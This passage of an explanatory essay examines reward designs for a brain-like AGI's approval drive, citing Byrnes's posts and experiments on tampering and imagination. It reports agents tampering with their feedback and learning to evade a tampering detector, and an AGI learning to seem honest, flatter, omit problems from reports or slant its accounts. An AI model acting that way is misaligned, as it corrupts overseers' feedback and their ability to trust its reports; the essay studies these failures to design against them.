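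In these systems the judge is a separate program, and training adjusts the other model to get better verdicts from it. A brain-like AGI would hold both the planner and the approver in one mind, and its approver would produce reward through a feeling attributed to the imagined person instead of a written verdict. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how quickly an AGI would find the flaws in its imagined Rosa. They do show that ordinary training on the reward is enough for a learner to find the flaws in a simulated person, without any separate goal of cheating.

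Researchers have only recently begun to check how well practice with simulated users prepares an assistant for real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's work with humans.

Some designers avoid the problem by not rewarding the simulated person's approval. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents on jobs such as booking travel, with a language model playing the customer. The agent is rewarded for moving a database towards the correct final state, so a pleasant conversation earns nothing by itself. This training raised the share of tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model completed in a customer-service test from 62.7% to 79.5%. The method works because the database records whether a booking was made. An AGI that wanted to know whether Rosa admired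 its report would have no such record to check.

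## Reward designs that tie approval to real people

Designers can't look up whether Rosa admires a report, but they could make an AGI's reward depend more on Rosa and less on its thoughts about her. They could check that she is in the room, give less reward for scenes the AGI imagines, label the concepts it uses for her feelings, restrict whose approval counts, or ask her directly about its actions. Nobody has tried any of these designs on a brain-like AGI. The case for each rests on Byrnes's theory, experiments with much simpler agents, and studies of how people tell imagination from reality.

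Two situations can help test each design. In one, the AGI pictures Rosa praising a report it hasn't written. In the other, it carefully checks a calculation nobody will look at, because it feels proud to imagine her watching. Designers would like to stop the daydream and keep the pride, but the circuit Byrnes proposes would reward both.

### Paying only when someone is there

The simplest design is a *presence gate*, which blocks Approval Reward unless sensors detect a real person reacting to the AGI. In Byrnes's circuit, it would disconnect the thought assessor that lets a mere thought of Rosa trigger the social attention reflex, and leave only the crude detectors for faces and voices. The rough formula for Approval Reward would become

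reward = g × friend setting × arousal × attributed feeling

where g is 1 while the sensors detect a person reacting and 0 the rest of the time.

This gate prevents the AGI from getting reward by daydreaming in an empty room or inventing admirers. But the AGI could still get reward by daydreaming during a meeting with Rosa, because her reactions to the meeting would open the gate while the AGI imagined the approval. It could also mistake her polite smile for approval, or arrange to work near people who praise everything.

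Crude detectors also respond to some things that aren't people. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes speculates that lifelike images seemed alive to adults in the Near East until some time around 1300–800 BC. He thinks this would explain why people fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. A gate with human-like detectors might open for a photograph of Rosa.

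Designers could replace the attributed feeling with a sensor reading, such as how widely Rosa smiles. The AGI's beliefs about her would no longer affect the reward, but the reward function would be behaviorist again. The AGI would learn to get smiles by any means, including showing the sensors a video of her smiling.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested agents that collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The agents read their feedback from the distance between pairs of blocks, so an agent could raise its score by pushing a block. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent did so in 78% of episodes. It collected apples worth only 1.0 points on average, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose feedback did not pass through the blocks.

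The researchers then trained a neural network to recognize tampering. They penalized the agent according to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%. The network had caught every case of tampering by an agent that trained without it. But an agent that trained with it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it tampered undetected. An AGI that got reward only while a presence gate was open would have the same reason to look for ways to open it, though real sensors might be harder to reach than the blocks.

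The main drawback of a presence gate is that it removes pride. Suppose the AGI has learned from Rosa's praise to value careful checking at V = 0.5. It then works out which checks she never sees, and these earn a reward of 0. With the same learning rule as in the daydreaming example and a learning rate of 0.3, the value of an unseen check falls to 0.35 after the first and to about 0.01 after the tenth. The AGI will still check carefully whenever Rosa might look. The gate also removes what stopped Alex from tricking Hugh, because Hugh is usually elsewhere when Alex thinks of the trick.

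### Paying less for imagined scenes

Instead of blocking imagined approval, the reward function could pay a reduced rate for it. Let q be its estimate of the chance that a scene is real, and let d be the share it pays for imagined scenes. It would then multiply Approval Reward by

q + d(1 − q)

If d = 0.1, an imagined scene brings a tenth of the usual reward when it is correctly tagged as imaginary, but the full reward when it is mistagged as real. So the design needs a tag that reliably separates imagination from perception.

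People also need a tag like this. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that the brain reuses its perceptual systems for imagining because those systems already contain what a person has learned about how things look, move and taste. This lets you imagine turning a couch to see whether it will fit through your door, but the brain then needs some way to distinguish the imagined couch from one you are actually seeing.

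Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested how people tell reality from imagination. Online participants imagined a tilted pattern of stripes while watching flickering visual noise. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern gradually appeared in the noise. Participants were then asked whether a real pattern had been on the screen. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know a real pattern may appear start looking for it.

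Among 272 people shown a real pattern while trying to imagine one, 41% said the pattern was real when it matched the one they were imagining, compared with 25% when it was tilted the other way. This counts against the theory that the brain recognizes its own images by the intention to form them, which predicts that people would dismiss a matching pattern as imaginary. Those who called a matching pattern real also rated their mental image as more vivid, at 3.12 out of 5 against 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined it.

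Dijkstra and Fleming explain the results with a model in which the brain adds the imagined and real signals together and calls the total real if it is strong enough:

V + αX > T

V is the strength of the mental image, X is the signal from the eyes, α is the weight given to that signal, and T is a threshold. A vivid enough image can pass the threshold without any signal from the eyes. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with no real pattern and kept recruiting until 40 people had reported seeing one, which took 339 usable participants. The people who made this mistake had reported more vivid images in the earlier trials than those who didn't (2.78 against 2.24).

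The real stripes were about as faint as people can detect. The experiments don't show that people often mistake an imagined friend for a real one. Dijkstra and Fleming say such confusions are rare in daily life because imagery is usually weak.

Dijkstra also led *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), which found the combined signal in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region near the temples. Changes in its activity predicted, trial by trial, when people would confuse imagination with perception. A network at the front of the brain represented the final judgment of real or not real. People's sense of certainty may not help them catch these errors, as Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming indicate in the title of their 2024 paper, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

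Signal strength would be a bad tag for distinguishing real praise from imagined praise in an AGI that received most of its praise as text, because it could compose an imaginary message as clear as a real one. *Imagery* (2026) argues that vividness can't be the only sign people use either. They can also notice whether a scene is plausible and whether they can control it, since they can move a mental image at will but not a real object. Dijkstra and colleagues think control is useful but unreliable evidence, because some images come to mind uninvited and people also control their attention when they look at real things.

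Programmers could run all of an AGI's imagined scenes in a duplicate of its world model, so that the reward function could treat everything that happens there as imaginary. The brain doesn't seem to do this. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that a brain with a second, complete perceptual system just for imagining would never confuse imagination with perception, but they consider this a very inefficient use of neural resources. Software is easier to copy, but the duplicate would have to include everything the AGI had learned about how the world works, and programmers would have to keep it up to date. Copying only the scene wouldn't be enough, because the AGI would need the rest of the model to imagine what happens next.

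The AGI would also have to store the tag with its memories. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes that mental images leave traces in memory, so people have to distinguish real from imagined when they remember, too. An AGI that remembered a compliment but had forgotten inventing it would receive the full reward.

Even a tag that perfectly separated perception from imagination might exclude real approval. Someone can realize an hour later that a remark was a compliment, without perceiving anything new. The reward function therefore needs to separate belief from make-believe instead. But if it gives full reward for beliefs about absent people, it also gives full reward for false ones.

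### Labels on the AGI's concepts

The reward function needs a way to identify which of the AGI's concepts represents Rosa being pleased, whether or not she is present. Byrnes's *biomimetic* option copies the solution he proposes for the brain, so the AGI would need human-like feelings for a thought assessor to learn from.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also describes an option based on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The AGI would watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions. Engineers would then find and label these concepts so that the reward function could respond to them. Byrnes briefly considers building the concepts by hand, but doubts that this makes sense. Most of the work is in connecting an emotion to faces, voices and situations, and the AGI has to learn those connections.

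Labels could let designers make finer distinctions than the human circuit can. Designers might find one concept for Rosa admiring a report and another for Rosa being polite about it, and connect only the first to the reward. If they could also find where the AGI distinguished believing from pretending, they could discount fantasies without relying on how vivid they were. The biomimetic option would be more likely to produce fantasy and pride together, as in people, and might also require the AGI to feel some spite.

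But a label gives the reward function access only to the AGI's opinion of what Rosa feels. An AGI that had convinced itself she loved careless reports would get full reward for writing them. The AGI would also get reward for any strange thought that activated the labelled concept, and if it considered enough thoughts, it would probably find some that did.

The labelling would be difficult. Byrnes thinks every option would benefit from a complete, detailed model of human emotions and moods, but none exists and he doesn't know how to get one soon. Our incomplete knowledge might be enough. Engineers would also have to decide whether to keep updating the labels as the AGI learned, and either choice has problems. Byrnes leans towards interpretability for now, but it would replace only part of the circuit. The AGI must also think about people's feelings at the right moments, and copying the human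 method is the only plausible way he can think of to make that happen.

### A fixed set of approvers

Designers could also decide whose approval the AGI wants. Byrnes thinks this would be fairly easy, because ordinary video classifiers could recognize particular people. He contrasts this with parents, who can only watch as their teenagers start to admire terrible people. In the rough formula, the designers would give Rosa a high friend setting and high arousal, and set arousal to zero for everyone outside the chosen group.

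An AGI built this way couldn't escape a strict boss's disapproval by thinking about an easygoing neighbor. Praise from flunkies or from its own copies would earn it no reward. Rosa's opinion would also continue to matter just as much to the AGI after it grew more powerful and needed her less, which might not be true if the AGI had a copy of the human circuit.

A video classifier that recognizes Rosa's face can't recognize a thought about her. For her opinion to count while she was away, a thought assessor would have to learn which thoughts went with the classifier's signal, and it might also respond to thoughts of someone similar. The AGI could then invent a kinder engineer with Rosa's voice and manner. Designers could prevent this by requiring the classifier to see her every time, but that would be a presence gate. The AGI could also still think of whichever approver in the group was kindest,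 or of Rosa on one of her good days.

Byrnes objects instead that designers can make the AGI want Hugh's approval but have little control over how it will try to get it. Hugh's approval may follow honest behavior only some of the time, but it always involves Hugh *expressing* approval. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to come across well instead of becoming the sort of AGI Hugh would admire. He also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how you come across affects what the other person does next. Designers could try to lock in the AGI's motives after it learned honest ways of getting approval and before it learned dishonest ones, but he doubts it would learn the honest ways first.

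Byrnes is more hopeful about starting from something the AGI enjoys, as Bob's pride started from his love of wine. He would give an AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things, and hopes these would grow into pride in being honest and clear. This might also help with self-generated approval, because people who care that much about the truth would probably disapprove of self-deception, and the AGI would know it. Byrnes would still have the AGI seek some approval from real people. He thinks this encourages flattery as well as good traits, such as respect for democratic fairness, and that designers would have to balance the two.

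A fixed group also stops the AGI from finding better people to admire. The woman who reported her employer's fraud could ignore her colleagues because she cared more about what her dead father would have thought. An AGI whose only approvers were those colleagues would have nobody else's approval to seek.

### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Suppose an AGI can either write a report or tamper with Rosa's rating form. Tampering adds 10 points to whatever she is rating. Her own ratings would be 2 points for the report and 0 for the tampering. If she always rates what the AGI has just done, the report gets 2 points and the tampering gets 10, so the AGI learns to tamper.

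*Decoupled approval*, the method that Uesato and colleagues propose, separates the action from the question. At each step the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same current habits for both. It carries out one of them and asks a person about the other, and it learns only from the answer. Assume that the AGI chooses each of its two options half the time:

| What Rosa rates | Average rating of the report | Average rating of tampering |
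|---|---|---|
| What the AGI has just done | 2 | 10 |
| An independently chosen action | 7 | 5 |
| An independently chosen action, when tampering raises only its own rating | 2 | 5 |

In the middle row, the AGI tampers half the time whichever option Rosa is rating, so both averages rise by 5 and the report keeps its lead. Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this. If tampering adds the same amount c to every rating that the agent could ask for, its average effect on what the agent learns is proportional to

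E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)] = 0

Here π(k) is the probability that the agent asks about action k, and ∇ log π(k) is the change to its habits that would make k more likely. The average of the product equals the product of the two averages because the agent chose the two actions independently. The second average is zero because probabilities add to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once.

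The person rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent simply prefers actions with high ratings, so it has no reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper. In the apple experiment, the ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, while an agent that learned in much the same way, but from approval of each action, tampered in 26%. Decoupling reduced this to 12%, and with another learning algorithm it reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. The agent whose feedback did not pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent that disturbed them equally often was probably not doing it on purpose. The results are encouraging, but the approval came from a program that already had the value of each action, so the experiment didn't test human judgment.

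The agents typically trained for about 100 million steps, far too many for people to rate. Uesato and colleagues point out that other agents have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those agents were rated on what they did. Rating an action that never happens is harder, because the person has to imagine how it would have turned out.

Designers might therefore want to put the questions to the AGI's model of Rosa instead of Rosa herself. This would help if the AGI had made its imagined Rosa more cheerful about *everything*, because the extra cheerfulness would cancel out, as in the middle row. But an AGI's excuses are usually more specific. If it wants to skip a check, it persuades itself that Rosa doesn't mind skipped checks, which raises the rating of that one action, as in the bottom row. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*, and their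 proof doesn't cover them.

They suggest that decoupling might still work if agents rarely take self-aggrandizing actions. In the example, tampering gets the higher rating only if the AGI does it more than 20% of the time. But an excuse made only once can become part of the AGI's model of Rosa, and it then changes her imagined answer whenever the AGI asks about skipping a check.

Decoupling also works only if the agent can ask about an action without taking it. An AGI can't ask its imagined Rosa about a daydream of her praise without picturing the daydream, and picturing it brings the reward.

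If the questions went to the real Rosa and only her answers brought reward, imagining her approval would bring none. The AGI would have no imagined approver to feel proud in front of, but it might still learn to behave well when nobody was watching, because Rosa can judge situations she will never see. Someone would have to describe those situations to her accurately, and if the AGI wrote the descriptions, it could slant them.

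### Keeping the pride without the fantasy

A strict gate stops fantasy by giving no reward for approval from imagined witnesses, but good conduct in private also depends on an imagined witness. A partial discount might work as a compromise, depending on how much the AGI could gain by doing something else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that imagining Rosa's approval would be worth 4 units of reward without a discount, both in a daydream and during a check no one sees. With a discount, the reward function gives only a fraction d of that amount. The effort of the check is equivalent to losing 1 unit, so the AGI will do it only if d is above 0.25. Ordinary work is worth 0.4 units at any given moment, so the AGI will prefer work to daydreaming only if d is below 0.1. No discount satisfies both conditions. If the effort were equivalent to losing only 0.2 units, any d between 0.05 and 0.1 would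 work. More generally, a discount can satisfy both conditions only if good conduct requires giving up less reward than ordinary work provides. It could preserve small acts of private honesty, but probably not those that require large sacrifices, where honesty matters most.

Designers could discount imagined approval and leave imagined disapproval at full strength. Alex would still feel bad about tricking Hugh, but he would gain little from picturing Hugh's praise. Byrnes's description of his own honesty suggests that this might preserve much of the motivation to be honest. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he also feels this shame when the other person wouldn't much mind, and annoying someone hardly bothers him when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he is mainly proud of being honest and afraid of failing at it.

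Without the pride, an AGI might have only the fear of getting caught. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI with this fear would just wait until it had a really good plan. The AGI would also have more reason to avoid thinking about its approvers, since those thoughts could make it feel bad but rarely good.

A more promising option may be to discount approval when the deed is imagined, rather than when the witness is. During an unseen check, the AGI imagines Rosa watching, but it really does the check. When it daydreams about a brilliant report, it imagines both Rosa and the report. The reward function could give full reward for imagined approval of things the AGI was really doing and none for things it only pictured. A log of the AGI's actions could supply some of the evidence, and it is easier to verify than a person's feelings.

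Nobody has tested this rule, and it would have loopholes. An AGI could keep revisiting a past good deed, as Byrnes does when he rereads his blog posts, so designers would have to limit how much reward each deed could bring. A log might show that the AGI ran a check but not that it did so carelessly. The rule also wouldn't help if the AGI imagined Rosa as too lenient or misunderstood her.

Pride may also need real contact to last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the pessimist says that people start to think or behave badly without social contact or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had great power for 30 years, yet stayed "pretty sane and humble". The optimist adds that even if people need occasional contact, designers might be able to find the mechanism behind that need and adjust it so that an AGI doesn't share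 it. Byrnes himself thinks pride in one's virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain setups.

Designers would probably have to combine several of these methods. For example, they could keep the group of approvers fixed, reward imagined approval only for things the AGI actually did, and regularly ask the real people about actions the AGI might take.

| Design | Imagining approval | Choosing lenient approvers | Shifting beliefs about approvers | Exploiting errors in the modelled approver | Pride when unobserved |
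|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence gate | Stops it when nobody is there | Stops invented approvers but not lenient real ones | Little protection, unless sensors replace the AGI's reading of feelings | Little protection, though real reactions correct some errors | Lost |
| Discount on imagined scenes | Weakens it if the tag is accurate | Weakens invented approvers only | No protection | No protection | Weakened equally |
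| Discount on imagined deeds | Stops credit for imaginary deeds, but not repeated credit for real ones | No protection | No protection | No protection | Mostly kept |
| Engineers' labels | Helps if they can label make-believe | No protection | No protection | No protection, and thoughts may also fool the labels | Depends on what they label |
| Fixed approvers | No protection | Strong protection, except against lookalikes and good moods | No protection | No protection | Kept |
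| Decoupled approval from real people | Stops it if only their answers bring reward | Strong protection if designers choose whom to ask | Strong protection, since the AGI's beliefs don't affect the answers | Avoids them, but real people also misjudge actions | Lost, though good conduct may remain |
| Decoupled approval from a simulated person | No protection | No protection | Helps only if the shift affects every rating equally | No protection | Kept |

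## Forming the internal judge of approval and keeping it accurate

Any design that keeps an AGI proud of good work in private also keeps it imagining someone who approves. The same reward will help the AGI face its mistakes if it imagines a Rosa who hates excuses, but will train it to tell a smooth story if it imagines a Rosa who likes one. Designers therefore need to know where an imagined approver's standards come from and what could spoil them later.

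### Two ways to become proud of something

Suppose a girl is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. She may have learned it because the cool older kids at school love princesses, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the *person-first* pathway. Or she may love the films so much that this has gradually become part of how she sees herself, which Byrnes calls the *desire-first* pathway. He thinks most cases fall somewhere between the two.

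The person-first pathway is the simpler one. The girl talks about princesses, the older kids visibly enjoy it, and their pleasure gives her Approval Reward. Later she can get the same reward just by imagining their pleasure.

Byrnes is "still a bit hazy" about how the desire-first pathway works, but he suggests two mechanisms that could operate together. The first, which is also behind Bob's pride in wine, is that being excited about a subject leads you to admire people who share your excitement. The second is a kind of cross-talk between thoughts. The proposed circuit uses your own feelings to represent other people's, so your excitement about princesses may carry over into your idea of how your listener feels. You then get Approval Reward for sharing something that *you* like.

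In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes attributed this second effect to a false belief that other people share your tastes. A smart AGI would soon correct that belief, and the pride might then disappear. He now leans towards an explanation that needs no false belief, in which case the pride might survive as the AGI learned more. He remains quite uncertain, and says he would like to settle the question because it is important.

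### Being honest and seeming honest

Byrnes expects person-first pride to teach an AGI to seem honest instead of being honest. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) adds that "don't be misleading" is no simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the AGI to track what the other person believes. Byrnes is pretty sure that the AGI would first learn not to get caught, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

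A standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning is to stop training after the learner has picked up the main pattern in the data but before it starts fitting the noise. Stopping early doesn't help if the learner picks up the wrong pattern first.

Person-first pride in being helpful has a similar problem. Most people don't consider it kind to keep pressing someone who is mistaken, so Byrnes thinks an AGI proud of being helpful in the ordinary sense would become a flatterer.

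His alternative, the innate dislike of confusion described earlier, relies on the desire-first pathway. The dislike wouldn't make an AGI safe by itself, since any capable agent wants to avoid confusion to achieve its goals. Any safety benefit would have to come from the pride that grows out of the dislike. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. One person's account of his own motives is weak evidence for how an AGI would develop.

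A truth-loving audience would disapprove of self-deception, and the AGI's dislike of confusion would also give it reasons to avoid self-generated approval. Imagining praise would not clear up any confusion, because the AGI would have made up the scene itself. If it falsely believed that Rosa loved careless reports, it would keep running into things it couldn't explain, such as why she sent them back.

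Disliking the feeling of confusion is not quite the same as loving truth, because a neat wrong explanation ends the feeling as well as the right one does, and an AGI won't be puzzled by complaints it never reads. People who care about truth also enjoy novels, so the AGI's imagined versions of them might not mind a fantasy that is openly a fantasy. Byrnes suspects that when he comes up with a good idea or a nice turn of phrase, some of the pleasure comes from imagining impressed readers.

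Cross-talk would also make the imagined approver less accurate. If the AGI's own excitement affects how it imagines Rosa, the imagined Rosa will enjoy the AGI's discoveries more than the real one does. The imagined Rosa may have excellent standards and still be a poor guide to what the real Rosa thinks.

Byrnes also says that someone who knew a lot about algorithms and nothing about people would never propose such a convoluted way to make an AGI honest. When he is pessimistic, he calls it a "Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would survive new technology, extreme power or self-modification. In more optimistic moods, he hopes it is a special case of something simpler that nobody has found yet. He doesn't know whether the desire-first pathway would require the AGI to have human-like emotions. His current favorite plan is to build an AGI that loves finding the truth and telling people about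 it, although he says he hates the plan and expects it to fail.

### The updating dilemma

Even a well-formed approver might not stay that way. It is part of the Learning Subsystem, so experience can keep changing it.

As described earlier, the brain trains its world model separately from its motivations. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers what would happen if designers stopped training an AGI's visceral reactions, its immediate feelings that something is good or bad, while it went on learning facts. They could stop this training completely or only in some situations.

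*Over-sculpting* means training these reactions until the AGI's desires fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. *Under-sculpting* means stopping so early that the desires can't adapt as the world and the AGI's understanding change. Byrnes's *visceral reaction updating dilemma* is that designers have to choose between these dangers for every learned reaction they train with labels such as "good" and "bad" or "honest" and "dishonest".

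Imagined Rosa shows how both choices could go wrong. Suppose early training went well. The AGI left a problem out of a report, Rosa found out and was upset, and the AGI now reacts with −1 to the thought of leaving problems out. It still leaves them out occasionally, when it is in a hurry.

Say that the designers keep updating this reaction from Rosa's responses. The AGI's work has become harder to check, so she notices only one omission in ten. When she notices, her response counts as −1. The rest of the time she is pleased to see so few problems, and her response counts as 0.5. Her average response to an omission is then

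0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35

As an illustration, with the learning rule from the daydreaming example and a learning rate of 0.1, the average reaction rises above zero after 13 omissions. From then on, the AGI imagines Rosa liking omissions. It has learned accurately from labels that no longer measure what the designers wanted, without making excuses or planning to corrupt its idea of her. Byrnes expects this to happen eventually, because new technology will bring situations that the labels don't fit.

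Suppose the designers freeze the reaction at −1 after early training. Rosa's pleased responses can no longer weaken it, but the reaction is attached to the AGI's concept of leaving a problem out of a report, which can go out of date. A year later the AGI might answer Rosa's questions in conversation instead of writing reports. It could steer her away from a problem by predicting what she would ask next, and this might not trigger the reaction at all.

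Byrnes calls this the problem of *concept extrapolation* and suggests several possible outcomes. The AGI might replace its old concept with new ones that it had no feelings about, so it would be indifferent to steering Rosa. It might dislike every option and do nothing, for instance because every answer leaves something out. Or it might form a preference more or less at random.

A person in a new situation can think it over and consult their own social feelings. Byrnes thinks this makes us overrate how well our concepts would work in an AGI. When we ask whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing", we are mostly asking whether it seems good to us, so the concept seems to handle every case. An AGI with a frozen label and no human-like social drives couldn't judge new cases this way. One commenter replied that chatbots such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar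 moral cases. Byrnes again attributes this to their imitating people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to do.

Freezing the AGI's model of a person also preserves any accidents in how it was formed. If the AGI got to know Rosa during a month when she was unusually generous, its model of her might stay too generous forever. Byrnes considers this a smaller problem than concept extrapolation. Another commenter pointed out that "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, but an AGI could have both problems at once.

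For a while Byrnes kept switching between the two approaches because each had its own danger. He now says that people face the same dilemma and that, if he has to choose, he would have designers mostly keep updating, as happens in people. He would trust the AGI to use foresight to protect the values it cares about. He avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them, and an AGI proud of its honesty could likewise avoid situations that would weaken that honesty. But an AGI that had already acquired a lenient Rosa could use the same foresight to avoid the meetings that would correct her.

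### Learning only from real people

Humans may have a partial way out of the dilemma. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he could never meet and saves 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so he presses it. The deal gets worse each day. By the tenth, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse to press it, even though nobody would ever find out.

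He had pressed the button before without being punished, so an agent that learned only from outward results would have learned that pressing it was fine. Byrnes's explanation is that people have a learned model that recognizes when they are thinking about someone, and it updates only when their senses detect a person who is there. The rest of the time it still works but doesn't learn. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they would benefit.

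One commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing, and attributed more of human decency to the police and to people's need for one another. Byrnes agreed and said he was claiming only that such kindness is possible, not that it is common.

A reaction that seldom updates can also get stuck. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm itself, and seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not cure it. An imagined approver could get stuck in the same way, so that a woman whose father mocked her singing might still imagine him mocking it after years of applause.

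Two experiments with language models seem to give conflicting evidence on whether to keep updating a judge. Shafayat and colleagues got more stable training from fixed answers, but training UserLM-2.0 required repeatedly retraining its judge. The source of the new information may explain the difference. In the first experiment, the updated answers came from the model being rewarded, while the retrained judge presumably had real conversations for comparison. If so, updating an imagined approver is useful when the new evidence comes from real people but risky when it comes from the AGI's own thoughts.

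### Wei Dai's objection

Some approvers, such as cartoon characters, can't supply new evidence. Commenting on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on philosophy and AI risk, asked whether this "fictional approval" was a promising approach for humans or AIs. He couldn't see how to ground it, and wrote that no feedback loop will correct the imagined approval if it drifts from what is actually good.

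Byrnes replied that his post contained no plan for making AGI safe and that he didn't have one. He said he studies unusual human motives to learn how motivation works, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds and then built a plane that didn't look like a bird. Anyone who did want to build an AGI with an imagined approver would still have to answer Wei Dai.

His objection covers two kinds of error. Alex may be wrong about what Hugh thinks, which meeting Hugh can correct. Hugh may also be wrong about what is good, in which case Alex will only learn the same mistake by modeling Hugh better. With a cartoon character, Alex can use the published stories to check whether he understands what the character thinks, but not whether the character's values are right.

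Wei Dai was especially worried about philosophy and long-term strategy, where it is hard to judge the quality of other people's work. Another commenter disagreed about strategy, arguing that a strategy eventually achieves its goals or doesn't, and that people can test one in a tabletop exercise. That kind of feedback would help an AGI learn which plans work, but it would be much less useful for learning which goals are worth having.

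Wei Dai also suggested that people may do good partly because of their limits, such as having only ordinary intelligence. Designers couldn't rely on limiting an AI's intelligence, because somebody would copy the design and remove the limit. The other commenter thought the important limits might instead be having a single body and growing up among others of similar ability.

### Whether people need real contact

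Byrnes's inner pessimist makes a related claim, that people's good conduct doesn't last without real contact or when they have unchecked power over others.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* cites no studies for this. The pessimist relies on the proverb that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and the optimist replies with the example of Lee Kuan Yew. In a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he asked a chatbot for more exceptions, and it suggested Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka, Cincinnatus, Atatürk and Nelson Mandela as well as Lee. He says he doesn't know much about any of them. As he recalls, the chatbot said that Mandela never had absolute power.

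Even if all six deserve their reputations, they show only that power doesn't corrupt everyone. To find out how often it does, researchers would have to compare the behavior of a group of people, including forgotten ones, before and after they gained power. They would also need a similar group who didn't gain power, since people change for other reasons.

Isolation and power might also do different kinds of damage. A hermit gets no reactions from other people, whereas a dictator gets constant reactions that his flunkies make sure are favorable. An AGI with millions of polite users would be more like the dictator, so it might have plenty of human contact and still learn very little about what people thought of it.

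The conversation experiments described earlier suggest that contact alone doesn't keep beliefs about approval accurate. People kept underestimating how much others liked them through long talks and months of living together. None of them were isolated or powerful, and they erred towards pessimism, so the results aren't direct evidence about corruption.

Because of the updating dilemma, the pessimist also doubts the optimist's suggestion that designers could remove an AGI's need for contact with people. The AGI's reactions would go out of date unless it kept updating them, and to do that it would have to learn from real people.

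### A schedule of feedback for an AGI

If the pessimist is right, designers would have to decide how often an AGI should hear from real people. A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on how many decisions it makes, not on how many days have passed. Suppose that each decision without feedback makes imagined Rosa more lenient by a small amount δ, and that each honest talk with the real Rosa removes a fraction f of the accumulated error. If the AGI makes N decisions between talks, the error just before each talk settles at

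error = Nδ / f

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that δ is 0.001 points on a ten-point scale of strictness and f is one half. A person who makes 20 such decisions a day and talks to Rosa once a week would misjudge her strictness by 0.28 points. An AGI that made 1,000 decisions a day would be wrong by 2 points even if it talked to her daily. With weekly talks the formula gives 14 points, which is more than the whole scale, so the imagined Rosa would have no standards left.

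More frequent talks help only if Rosa is frank. If politeness makes her always sound 3 points more lenient than she is, the error settles at 3 + Nδ/f. Daily talks would leave the AGI wrong by 5 points, and hourly ones by about 3.1. Frequent talks would also give the AGI more chances to learn what Rosa fails to notice, such as the omissions in the example where she caught one in ten.

In that example, the AGI stays ashamed of omissions only if Rosa notices more than a third of them. Designers could therefore wait to update the AGI's reaction until someone has audited the report by searching the records and showing Rosa everything they found before she responds. If audits caught nine omissions in ten, her average response to an omission would be −0.85. The designers could pick reports to audit at random after the AGI had finished them.

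This would copy the human arrangement, except that the reaction would update when Rosa knew the facts instead of whenever she was present. Between audits, the AGI would still be rewarded for imagining her approval of careful work, so its pride wouldn't fade after a few unseen checks, as it would with a presence gate.

Concept extrapolation causes trouble in unfamiliar situations, but random audits would mostly cover familiar work, so the designers would need extra audits of the AGI's conversations when it moved to them from reports. They would also need people other than Rosa to question her standards, since she can't correct her own blind spots. Nobody has tried such a schedule on a brain-like AGI, and it would get harder to carry out as the AGI's work became harder for people to understand.

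The AGI might also change Rosa's own preferences. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AGI which follows social norms could gradually and unintentionally shift them towards something it wants. The optimist answers that an AGI with good values would notice the pattern and object, because it would have the foresight that human culture lacks. But after years of reading smooth, reassuring reports, Rosa might come to prefer them. The imagined Rosa and the real one would then agree, and an audit that relied on her judgment would not reveal the problem. Designers could compare her answers with ones she gave years earlier, but they would still have to decide whether her judgment had improved or she had just become easier to please.
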